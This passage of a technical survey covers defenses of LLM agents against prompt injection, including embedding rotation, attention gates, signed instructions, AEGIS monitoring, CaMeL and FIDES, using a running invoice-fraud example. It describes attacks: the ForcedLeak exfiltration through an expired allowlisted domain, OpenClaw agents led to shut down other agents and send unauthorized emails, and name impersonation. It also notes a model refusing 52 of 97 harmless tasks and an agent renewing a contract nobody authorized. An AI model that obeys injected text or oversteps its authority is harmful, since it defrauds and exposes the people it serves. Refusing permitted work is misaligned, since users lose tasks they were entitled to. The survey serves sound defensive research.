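| StruQ's tests, unfamiliar data | 45 | 51 | 36 |

With both ISE and ASIDE, a probe could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the level of an ordinary model with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues gave only the injected text the unrotated embeddings of an instruction, and the model obeyed it almost twice as often. The rotation therefore helps, but some attacks still succeed, so a clear internal label doesn't guarantee that the model acts on it.

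ASIDE did badly when Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model that uses tools. The model then completed only 10 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and almost none in three others. Its score on a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt fell from 68 to 52 percent. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the whole model on short, single-exchange tasks damaged its other abilities. They also report that ASIDE was less robust to adaptive attacks than their own method.

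Newer designs intervene in attention, the step where a token collects information from earlier tokens. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the model, can dilute a signal added at the start. They therefore also add a learned term to the attention scores, which depends on the origins of the two tokens and strongly reduces attention from the model's own output to external text. They report near-zero attack success on four sets of injections and robustness to attackers with full access. But an assistant that pays invoices has to read external text to find the amount, so a defense can't block all attention to that text.

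Shilov and colleagues' defense gives each attention head, one of many units that collect information in parallel, its own learned gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight exp(sⱼ) the head would otherwise give token j, and its value depends on whether the harness marked the token as trusted. If a head would give equal weight to the user's request and an injected order, gates of 1 and 0.1 give the request about 91 percent of the attention and the order 9 percent. Other heads can still use facts from the untrusted text. The gates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 total only 46,080 numbers, and adding them barely changed its performance on standard tests.

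The best trained attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, but at most 10 percent of the time against the gated version. The true worst case could be higher, because the attacker trained directly against the gates rarely succeeded and so had little feedback to learn from. An attacker trained against another defense did better. Attackers with full access to the weights could still break half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computation.

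The gates rely on a hard boundary between trusted and untrusted text. When the user delegates authority to a repository's AGENTS file, the harness would have to mark the whole file as trusted, including any line a stranger had added.

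## Establishing who wrote a text

Defenses that build role labels into a model still depend on the harness to assign the right label. A harness normally has information about which tool returned a passage, but it may have none about who wrote it, and it often discards the information it has. The harness and the systems around it can check accounts, keys and signatures before the model reads anything, but each check establishes something narrower than who wrote a text.

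### How a text loses its origin

Software loses a text's origin when it copies the text somewhere new without the record of where it came from. This happens routinely in summaries. For example, the early version of Codex put its summary of a conversation under the assistant's label. A summary can also merge several sources into one sentence, which then has no single author to record.

Such text stays in use longer when an agent stores it in memory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, loads an agent's instruction files into the context on every turn, and the agent can rewrite those files. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a case from a two-week study in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents. An outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution", and the agent's memory file linked to a copy that outsiders could edit. Someone later added "holidays" that prescribed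 certain behavior. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorized emails. Checking who wrote the document when the agent saved the link would not have prevented this, because the harmful text was added later.

A text's origin can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that when a harness rebuilds a context, it may give outside text a higher role label than the text first had. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would then follow the outsider's instructions.

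### Sender details from the harness

Chat programs label each message with a name that the sender can usually choose. In another case from the same study, someone changed their display name to match an agent's owner and wrote to the agent in a new channel. The agent accepted the impostor as its owner and gave them full control. Servers in 4.2BSD had a similar flaw, because they relied on a source address that the sender filled in.

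Maiti's remedy, designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, is to wrap every incoming message in a metadata envelope. The envelope contains the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the routing, which the harness writes itself instead of reading from the message. The model is instructed to rely only on the envelope to determine who sent a message and with what authority. Display names, quoted messages and tool outputs are marked as untrusted.

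If the harness takes the sender's identity from an account login, the envelope identifies the account that sent the message. It doesn't show that the account's owner sent the message or wrote the text. The model also can't verify the envelope. Maiti calls it "cryptographically structured" but describes no signature, and a model would read a signature as more tokens anyway. Maiti admits that the envelope is the "most brittle" of the company's four layers of defense, because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input. The paper matches the layers to attacks from the earlier study but gives no success rates with and without the envelope, so the envelope's benefit is unknown.

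The harness can use the same information more reliably in its own code. For example, it could refuse calls to the payment tool unless the task began with a message from an employee in the accounts department. The wording of an email can't change the result of that check. In the invoice case, though, the task did begin with a message from such an employee, so the check would not have blocked the payment.

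### Signed instructions

A digital signature lets a recipient check a message without trusting the route it took. The signer uses a private key k to compute a signature σ = Sign(k, m) for the message m. Anyone with the matching public key K can run Verify(K, m, σ), which in practice succeeds only if someone with k signed exactly m. If a thief changes one digit of an account number in a signed message, verification fails. The harness has to run this check before it adds the message to the context, because a model can't tell a real result from an email that contains the words "signature valid".

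A signature can also cover a description of the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a task token, which ties a task to the person who started it and to the running agent. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each intended for a specific resource and action. If the token is signed, a payment service can check that a payment request belongs to a task an employee started.

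A signature check shows that someone with the key approved the message, so a message signed with a stolen key also passes. The check doesn't show when the signer meant the message to apply. Last month's order to "pay the supplier's latest invoice" would still verify today, so the signed text needs a date and a task number, and the verifier has to reject repeats.

A valid credential also doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do with it. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorized the agent to enter into a contract.

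In the invoice case, a signature on the employee's order would not cover the account number, because the order leaves it out. The employee could fix this by copying the account number from the company's records into the order, but would then be doing part of the assistant's job.

### Pinned and signed tool descriptions

Tool descriptions need their own check because models tend to follow attacks in them more readily than attacks in tool outputs. To pin a description, a reviewer approves its text and the harness stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with different text. Whenever the tool's server sends a description, the harness hashes it and blocks the tool if the result differs from the stored hash.

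Pinning lets the harness confirm that a tool's description is the one the reviewer approved. A publisher's signature proves who released the description and can also cover later versions. Neither shows that the description is harmless or accurate. They also don't cover the tool's results, so a pinned mail tool would still deliver the thief's email.

Organizations must choose between installing updates quickly and reviewing them first. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. Anthropic's advice on infrastructure software favors speed. Pomerium, a vendor of access software, reports in *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) that organizations should install signed updates from trusted suppliers automatically wherever they can tolerate an occasional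 outage, because attackers now exploit known flaws so quickly that delay has become the main risk.

A company could follow both by patching its mail tool's code automatically but holding back changes to the tool's description or list of actions. The company would still be exposed if the supplier turned hostile or its signing key were stolen, because a malicious update would then carry a valid signature.

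### Identifying the running agent

A payment service also needs to know which program is calling it. Many agents use their owner's password or carry an API key, a fixed string that a program presents to a service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, points out that an API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. Maiti found 12 API keys in a single agent's startup file. Shared credentials also make it hard to tell afterward whether the employee or the assistant made a payment.

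Workload identity gives each running program its own credential. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, and SPIRE, software that implements it and supports attestation. Attestation is evidence about a program or machine that another system can check, such as which software it is running. Attestation could prove to the payment service that a request came from the company's approved assistant on an approved server, but not that the assistant was still working for the employee.

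Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, address this gap for agents on shared scientific computers. They are concerned with the "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials but follows instructions that an attacker planted in a data file or a tool's output. Their system, AEGIS, attests what an agent does rather than who it is:

1. Before a job starts, AEGIS signs a profile of what the task requires, such as file locations, network destinations, tools and data volumes. It ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
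2. A monitor on each machine records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes.
3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and with the activity of other agents.
4. If the agent violates the profile, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to files, suspends it or ends it, depending on the severity.

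AEGIS detected all four of the researchers' attacks in each of three trials, after a median of about half a second. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, although with so few actions tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Before detection, the attacks had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little data to steal but enough for a payment order.

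Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can contain a violation but not prevent its first step, and that it can't detect harm that the profile permits. For example, a payment to the thief through the approved payment service would look like any other payment. AEGIS also relies on each machine's operating system, the monitor and the job scheduler being free of intruders.

### Anthropic's guide and the work at NIST

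Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) combines several of these measures. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, and memory protected against poisoning. It also warns that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. According to Pomerium, the guide also calls for each service to accept connections only from callers named in its policy. At the guide's highest tier, the system rechecks authorization at every action.

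The guide also recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege from what an agent can reach to what each of its tools can do, how often and where. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* states the rule as "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task". For instance, the invoice assistant's only payment tool could be limited to registered suppliers.

According to notes on the guide published by jc-aiwiki, designers should ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Rate limits and extra steps deter a person, but an automated attacker can keep retrying indefinitely with almost no effort. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly distinguishes between hard and soft boundaries for its own products. Training, system prompts and classifiers can influence an agent but can't guarantee its behavior, so limits on its files, network and execution environment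 have to provide the hard boundary. By this standard, an envelope that only the model reads is a soft boundary, while a signature check in the harness is a hard one.

The guide's entry-level advice may fail this test. It accepts short-lived tokens as a baseline, but Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, objects that a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, doesn't pass. Expiry only limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. As a remedy, NIST mentions tying the token to a secret key that the sender must prove it holds. The guide's higher tiers also ask for certificates on both sides of a connection and keys protected by hardware, so the objection applies mainly to organizations that stop at the baseline.

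US government guidance on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It proposes tracking the provenance of prompts and data so that policy can take it into account. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), reports that respondents to a separate NIST request widely agreed that existing security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

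The project initially covers agents inside an organization and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. It would help the company identify its own invoice assistant but not an unknown agent that sends the company an invoice.

### The confused deputy

Even perfect identification would not stop a genuine agent from acting for an attacker. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to files in that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

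Every identity in this story was genuine, and the operating system correctly determined that the compiler had permission to write to the file. In a passage quoted in lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023), Hardy blames the compiler's running with "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own license. According to the slides, simple patches fail because barring the compiler from writing any user's output to SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to use the directory, while protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed.

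Hardy's solution was capabilities, which both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. A payment tool could work similarly by accepting only entries from the company's supplier register, not bare account numbers. An email could then mention any account, but the assistant could pay only those in the register.

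A genuine sender can also pass on hostile text. If the employee forwards the thief's email to the assistant with the note "please deal with this", the envelope correctly names the employee as the sender. Signing the message would make matters worse, because the employee's signature would then cover the thief's sentence. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates the absence of confused deputy attacks to information flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted data can influence. Identifying the program or the sender doesn't show what each piece of untrusted data can influence.

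### A trusted domain for five dollars

The security firm Noma found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that shows how several apparently trustworthy parts can combine into an attack. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their websites for people interested in their products. Noma's researchers hid instructions in the form's description field, and the software stored them in the company's customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent followed the instructions as well as the request. The text had come from an anonymous visitor but reached the agent as a company record.

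Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the instructions had the agent add an image to its answer, with customers' email addresses written into the image's web address. Loading the image would send the stolen data to whoever ran that site. Salesforce restricted which domains its interface could load images from, but the list of permitted domains included one whose registration had expired. The researchers bought that domain for about five dollars, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

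The list identified a domain name, but the trust was in whoever held that name when Salesforce added it. A stronger check of the name would not have helped, because the researchers did control the domain. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed the flaw by September 8, 2025, and that the researchers made it public on September 25. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. This is a hard boundary, but it still depends on someone noticing when a listed domain changes owner.

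### Which checks would protect the invoice

The company could combine all these measures, and each would stop a different version of the fraud.

| How the thief attacks | Check that can stop it |
|---|---|
| Writes from a new address under the supplier's display name | The harness compares the sender's address with the one on file |
| Alters the mail tool's description to redirect payments | The harness compares the description with the pinned version |
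| Copies the assistant's API key and calls the payment service | The service requires a key that only the approved program holds |
| Plants a note in memory that the employee approved the new account | The harness requires the employee's signature for an approval |
| Writes from the supplier's own mailbox | No check on the sender, the tool or the agent |
| Gets the employee to forward the email | No check on the sender, the tool or the agent |

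In the last two rows, the company has to check the account number itself. O'Reilly proposes that ordinary software should check every action an agent proposes, whatever led to the proposal. In its example, the software approves invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and refers anything above $10,000 to a person. A $9,000 invoice with the supplier's name and the thief's account number would still pass, unless the payment service also took the account number from the vendor register.

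The supplier may really have changed banks, so the company also needs a safe way to update the register. Asking the employee to click "allow" is weak protection, because the employee sees the same email as the assistant. NIST warns that people who face too many such requests start approving them without thinking. The employee could instead call the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The call also checks origin, but through a channel that a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox probably doesn't control.

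## Carrying provenance through an agent's actions

Even if the company establishes who sent the invoice email, the assistant may copy the account number into a payment request without recording where the number came from. Information flow control preserves that record. It labels data by source and sensitivity, carries the labels through each computation, and checks them before the assistant acts.

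### How labels combine

The method dates from the 1970s. In 1976, Dorothy Denning arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination. A year later, Kenneth Biba used ordered labels to protect data from corruption by less trusted sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies both ideas to language model agents.

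An integrity label records whether the source of some data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records whether the data is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When a computation uses several inputs, its result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔:

label(result) = label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

The result is therefore as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. A summary of a public web page (U, L) and an internal salary file (T, H) has the label (U, H). Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, calls the integrity part of this rule Biba's low-water-mark rule.

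Labels can also be lists of people. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both. For integrity, the lists contain possible writers, so the combined text's list includes all four people, since any of them could have influenced it.

In the invoice case, the integrity labels would be as follows.

| Data | Source | Integrity |
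|---|---|---|
| The order to pay the supplier | The employee | Trusted |
| The account number on file | The company's supplier register | Trusted |
| The amount and due date | The email | Untrusted |
| The new account number | The email | Untrusted |
| A payment to the account on file, for the emailed amount | Register and email | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues describe one policy that allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its inputs are trusted. Under this policy, the harness would block a payment to the new account or send it to someone for approval. The check works whether the email orders the assistant to use the new account or only states that the supplier has changed banks, because it depends on where the account number came from, not on how the email is worded.

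The last row shows that the same policy would block an honest invoice, because the amount also came from an email. The company needs a finer rule. For example, it could require the account number to come from the register but accept amounts below a limit from an email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stricter rule, under which a payment tool never runs with an untrusted recipient or amount. That rule would be practical only if a company took amounts from its own purchase orders.

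A second policy protects confidentiality by blocking any call that would send data to someone who isn't permitted to read it. If an injected order makes the assistant attach the payroll to a reply to the supplier, the call fails because the supplier isn't permitted to read the payroll. The policy limits what an injection can achieve but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

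An ordinary program can label each variable separately, but a language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can say precisely which passages influenced an output. A cautious harness therefore gives the output the join of all the labels in the context. After the assistant reads one email, everything it proposes is untrusted, including a payment to the account on file. When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on an ordinary agent this way, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent.

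Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed a way to keep the planning model's context clean. It uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. Applied to the invoice, it works like this:

1. The privileged model, which can request tool calls, reads the employee's order and asks for the supplier's latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the name $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
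3. The privileged model asks for the account number and amount in $VAR1.
4. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks for a payment using $VAR2. The controller fills in the details and makes it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify the answer's form, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories.

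The thief's account number still reaches the payment tool. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw, according to *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can change the address, though not the plan.

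### CaMeL's labeled program

DeepMind's answer, CaMeL, combines the two models with labels. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email = find_email("latest invoice from the supplier")
details = quarantined_model("Extract account and amount", email)
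send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although, unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't carry a right to use a resource. The email comes from outside the company and the details come from the email, so the interpreter marks both as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call. This makes the interpreter a policy decision point inside the agent. In this example, the policy for send_money would detect that the account number is untrusted and deny the payment or refer it to the employee. A program that took the account number from the supplier register would pass that part of the check.

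*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity for the protection that comes from planning in advance, so that the agent can only follow a plan based on trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, if the agent pays an invoice today when the email says it is urgent, and on its due date otherwise, whoever writes the email decides when the company pays.

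### FIDES and selective hiding

In FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, the planner chooses each tool call after it receives the previous result, as an ordinary agent does, rather than planning the whole task in advance. FIDES hides a piece of a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the planner might receive an email's trusted timestamp and a variable name in place of the untrusted body.

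FIDES also labels each part of a proposed call separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text in its body. The planner can ask a quarantined model questions about a variable, and the answers go into new variables. It can also reveal a variable to itself, but its context then gets a more restrictive label and it is permitted fewer actions afterward.

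Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text to decide what to do next. FIDES lets the planner restrict the form of the answer and includes that form in the label. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice among 200 registered suppliers carries less than eight, and free text has no such limit. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry if any recent email proposes a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether one does, sees only the yes or no, and creates the entry from details it never reads.

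A policy can accept such short answers because they are unlikely to contain a working injection. But even a one-bit answer can help a thief, such as a false "yes" when the question is whether an invoice is genuine. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, so their results don't show how safe they are.

| | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Privileged model, step by step | Privileged model, in one program | Planner model, step by step |
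| Who reads untrusted text | Quarantined model | Quarantined model | Quarantined model, and the planner if it reveals a variable |
| What the software tracks | Variables | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Labels on each value and on the planner's context |
| Policy check | None | Before each tool call, in the interpreter | Before each tool call, in the agent loop |

### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

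AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and reviewed the attacks the benchmark counted as successful. They confirmed 152 successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES when it hid text but did not check policies, and none when it did both.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

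Protection also cost many completed tasks. The table gives the share that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent (percent) | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, the unprotected agent completed about 84 percent of tasks, the ordinary agent with labels 42 percent, and FIDES 50 percent. A user who switched from the unprotected agent to FIDES would therefore lose about four in ten of the tasks that agent completed. A stronger model reduced the loss. Under FIDES, OpenAI's o1 completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4o, because it made fewer mistakes with variables.

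Recent tests of CaMeL show a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's published code to a different setup, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran it without any security policies, so these drops come from planning in advance and hiding data. Policies that block payments or messages would lower completion further.

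AgentDojo is also becoming too easy to show what labels contribute. Peters-Gill and colleagues split its tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5 percent, though Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The models in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) resisted all 105 attacks, even without policy enforcement. These attacks are fixed, so the models may still need protection from attackers who adapt.

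### Labels lost between agents

Giving every agent in a group its own CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had added a line to the database with a request to also send the details to an outside email address.

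The database agent and the orchestrator both kept that line in variables and followed their plans. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instructions to the notification agent, which treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the attacker's line as an instruction and added an email to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. An invoice assistant that hands its payments to a separate payment agent could turn the thief's sentence into an instruction in the same way.

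Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and variables that it cannot see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

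The method assumes that agents form a tree in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely have no clear boundary at which to separate instructions from data.

### Proved and measured protection in Composable Trust

Shkolnikov's system lets the model read untrusted text, but ordinary code has final control over actions. Each input is assigned one of four trust levels. From highest to lowest, these are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web or tool results. The system has two layers of protection.

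The first layer is a monitor, a piece of code that reads only the trust levels. It takes the operation from the highest level present and permits an action only if the inputs that control the action meet a trust threshold. Shkolnikov proved that no lower-level input can change the operation or authorize an action. The proof checks all 8,729 configurations of a small version of the system and extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The result holds however the model behaves, but it assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the monitor.

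The second layer tries to keep injected text from affecting the answer. Before the final answer, the model rewrites each lower-trust input as plain facts without commands. The harness then puts the results in blocks marked with their trust levels and a random code that an attacker can't guess. This layer depends on the model following instructions, so Shkolnikov could only measure how well it works.

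With the second layer, an unmodified Gemma 4 26B resisted 94 percent of injections, up from 27 percent. Answer quality fell by about 4 percent, but that was a difference of one good answer (22 instead of 23) on a test of only 30 ordinary tasks. Against attackers who adapted to the defense, the model resisted 87 percent of injections, though with only 30 scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent. In one failure, the model was supposed to summarize the relationship between two characters but followed the injected text and wrote a haiku instead.

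The proof alone would not protect the invoice, because the monitor establishes that the employee authorized a payment but may treat the account number as material for that payment. The company would have to define the account number as one of the inputs that control the action. The second layer wasn't clearly effective against false facts either. Planted claims stayed out of 82 percent of answers with it and 67 percent without it, but the test was too small to show whether the difference was real.

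### Four conditions for a faithful agent

These systems protect different things, which makes them hard to compare. Qu and colleagues propose a common standard based on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source code prescribes, and on their account an agent is correct if its actions faithfully reflect what the user intended. They break this standard down into four conditions.

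| Condition | What it requires | How the invoice assistant could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction, including any authority the user delegated | It forwards the mailbox because an email contains an order to do so |
| Data flow integrity | The data in a tool call comes from permitted sources and goes to permitted destinations | It copies the emailed account number into a payment |
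| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | It pays a doubtful invoice because the email praises the sender's honesty |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | The mail tool secretly copies messages to its maker |

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are jointly sufficient because an agent only reasons about data, constructs tool calls and executes them, and each condition blocks a way for an attacker to corrupt one of these operations. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier when two have similar names.

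None of the 11 defenses they assess meets all four conditions. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity but with neither of the other two. Even this may overstate what the existing software does, because Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. Suppose a program starts with the account on file and replaces it only if an email mentions a new bank. If the email doesn't mention one, the account on file keeps its trusted tag, even though the email's author determined which account the program used.

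Judgment integrity is the hardest condition to enforce. If q is the user's request, d the data the agent must read and δ an addition that should make no difference, the agent's decision J has to satisfy

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

One way to test judgment integrity is to add irrelevant praise to a document and see whether the verdict changes. Critics may still find the condition too vague to be useful, because it is hard to determine what should make no difference. If the supplier register contradicts the emailed account number, a careful reader would still pay the account on file, so an assistant that pays the new one violates the condition. Judgment integrity protects against manipulation, but if the company has no other record, a convincing lie would deceive a careful reader too, and the assistant could meet the condition and still pay the thief.

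Another objection is that no practical system can meet all four conditions. Qu and colleagues reply that the conditions are an ideal to measure systems against, much as formal verification defines what a correct program is even when nobody can yet verify a large one.

### What labels miss

A label records where data came from, not whether the data is true or the agent interpreted it well. When an agent reviews a paper or ranks products, the untrusted text is the evidence, so no architecture can keep it out of the decision. Marking the resulting score as untrusted doesn't make it fairer.

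False data can also enter through a field that the policy allows to hold untrusted data. If the invoice policy accepts emailed amounts below $10,000, a thief who alters the email can't redirect the payment but can raise the amount from $900 to $9,000. FIDES has a similar weakness with messages. An email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would send that summary to the right person. A company can prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of email.

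An agent can make a poor decision without violating any rule. One AgentDojo task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, so the planner received only dates and amounts. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. Every input to that decision was trusted, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

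Some tasks require the agent to follow directions from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if its steps depend on what the tools return. These made up 5 percent of workspace tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks, but about 43 percent of banking and Slack tasks. A typical banking task is to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because injection attacks work by getting an agent to follow instructions from untrusted sources such as that file.

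CaMeL has more trouble with such tasks because its planner has to foresee every possibility. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Planning ahead is much harder when the agent controls a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for that work averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

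One response is to accept less capable agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Such designs suit an invoice assistant, which does the same few things every day, but they suit a coding agent less well because what it should do next often depends on the files in a repository.

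### Label creep

Because labels only become more restrictive, a long-running agent gradually loses the ability to act. Security researchers call this label creep. If one in ten texts that an agent reads is untrusted, its context has about a 12 percent chance of still being trusted after 20 texts (0.9²⁰). Lists of permitted readers shrink too, so an agent that combines enough documents may produce a summary that nobody is allowed to read.

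Better design delays this loss of usefulness. FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables, and a harness can start a fresh context for each task. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents with different sizes, connections and members. Some arrangements lost less usefulness than others, but none could prevent the loss entirely. The paper concludes that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

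*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a milder restriction on an agent that reads untrusted data, in which the agent's privileges drop to those of the data's source instead of disappearing. For example, if suppliers may ask about the status of their own invoices, an assistant that has read a supplier's email could still look up those invoices and reply to that supplier, but couldn't change the register.

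*APPA* (2026) lets an organization register trusted transformations that return data with a less restrictive label. For example, a program might compare an emailed account number with the register and return a trusted result only if they match. The system's safety then depends on that program, because a transformation that returns too permissive a label allows actions the policy should have blocked. Costa and colleagues mention marking a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector has cleared it. This would make many blocked tasks possible again, but an attacker who fooled the detector would have a trusted document.

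### The cost of approvals and policies

People can also relax labels by approving individual actions, but they approve carelessly when they get too many requests. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing the policy whenever the number of requests rises.

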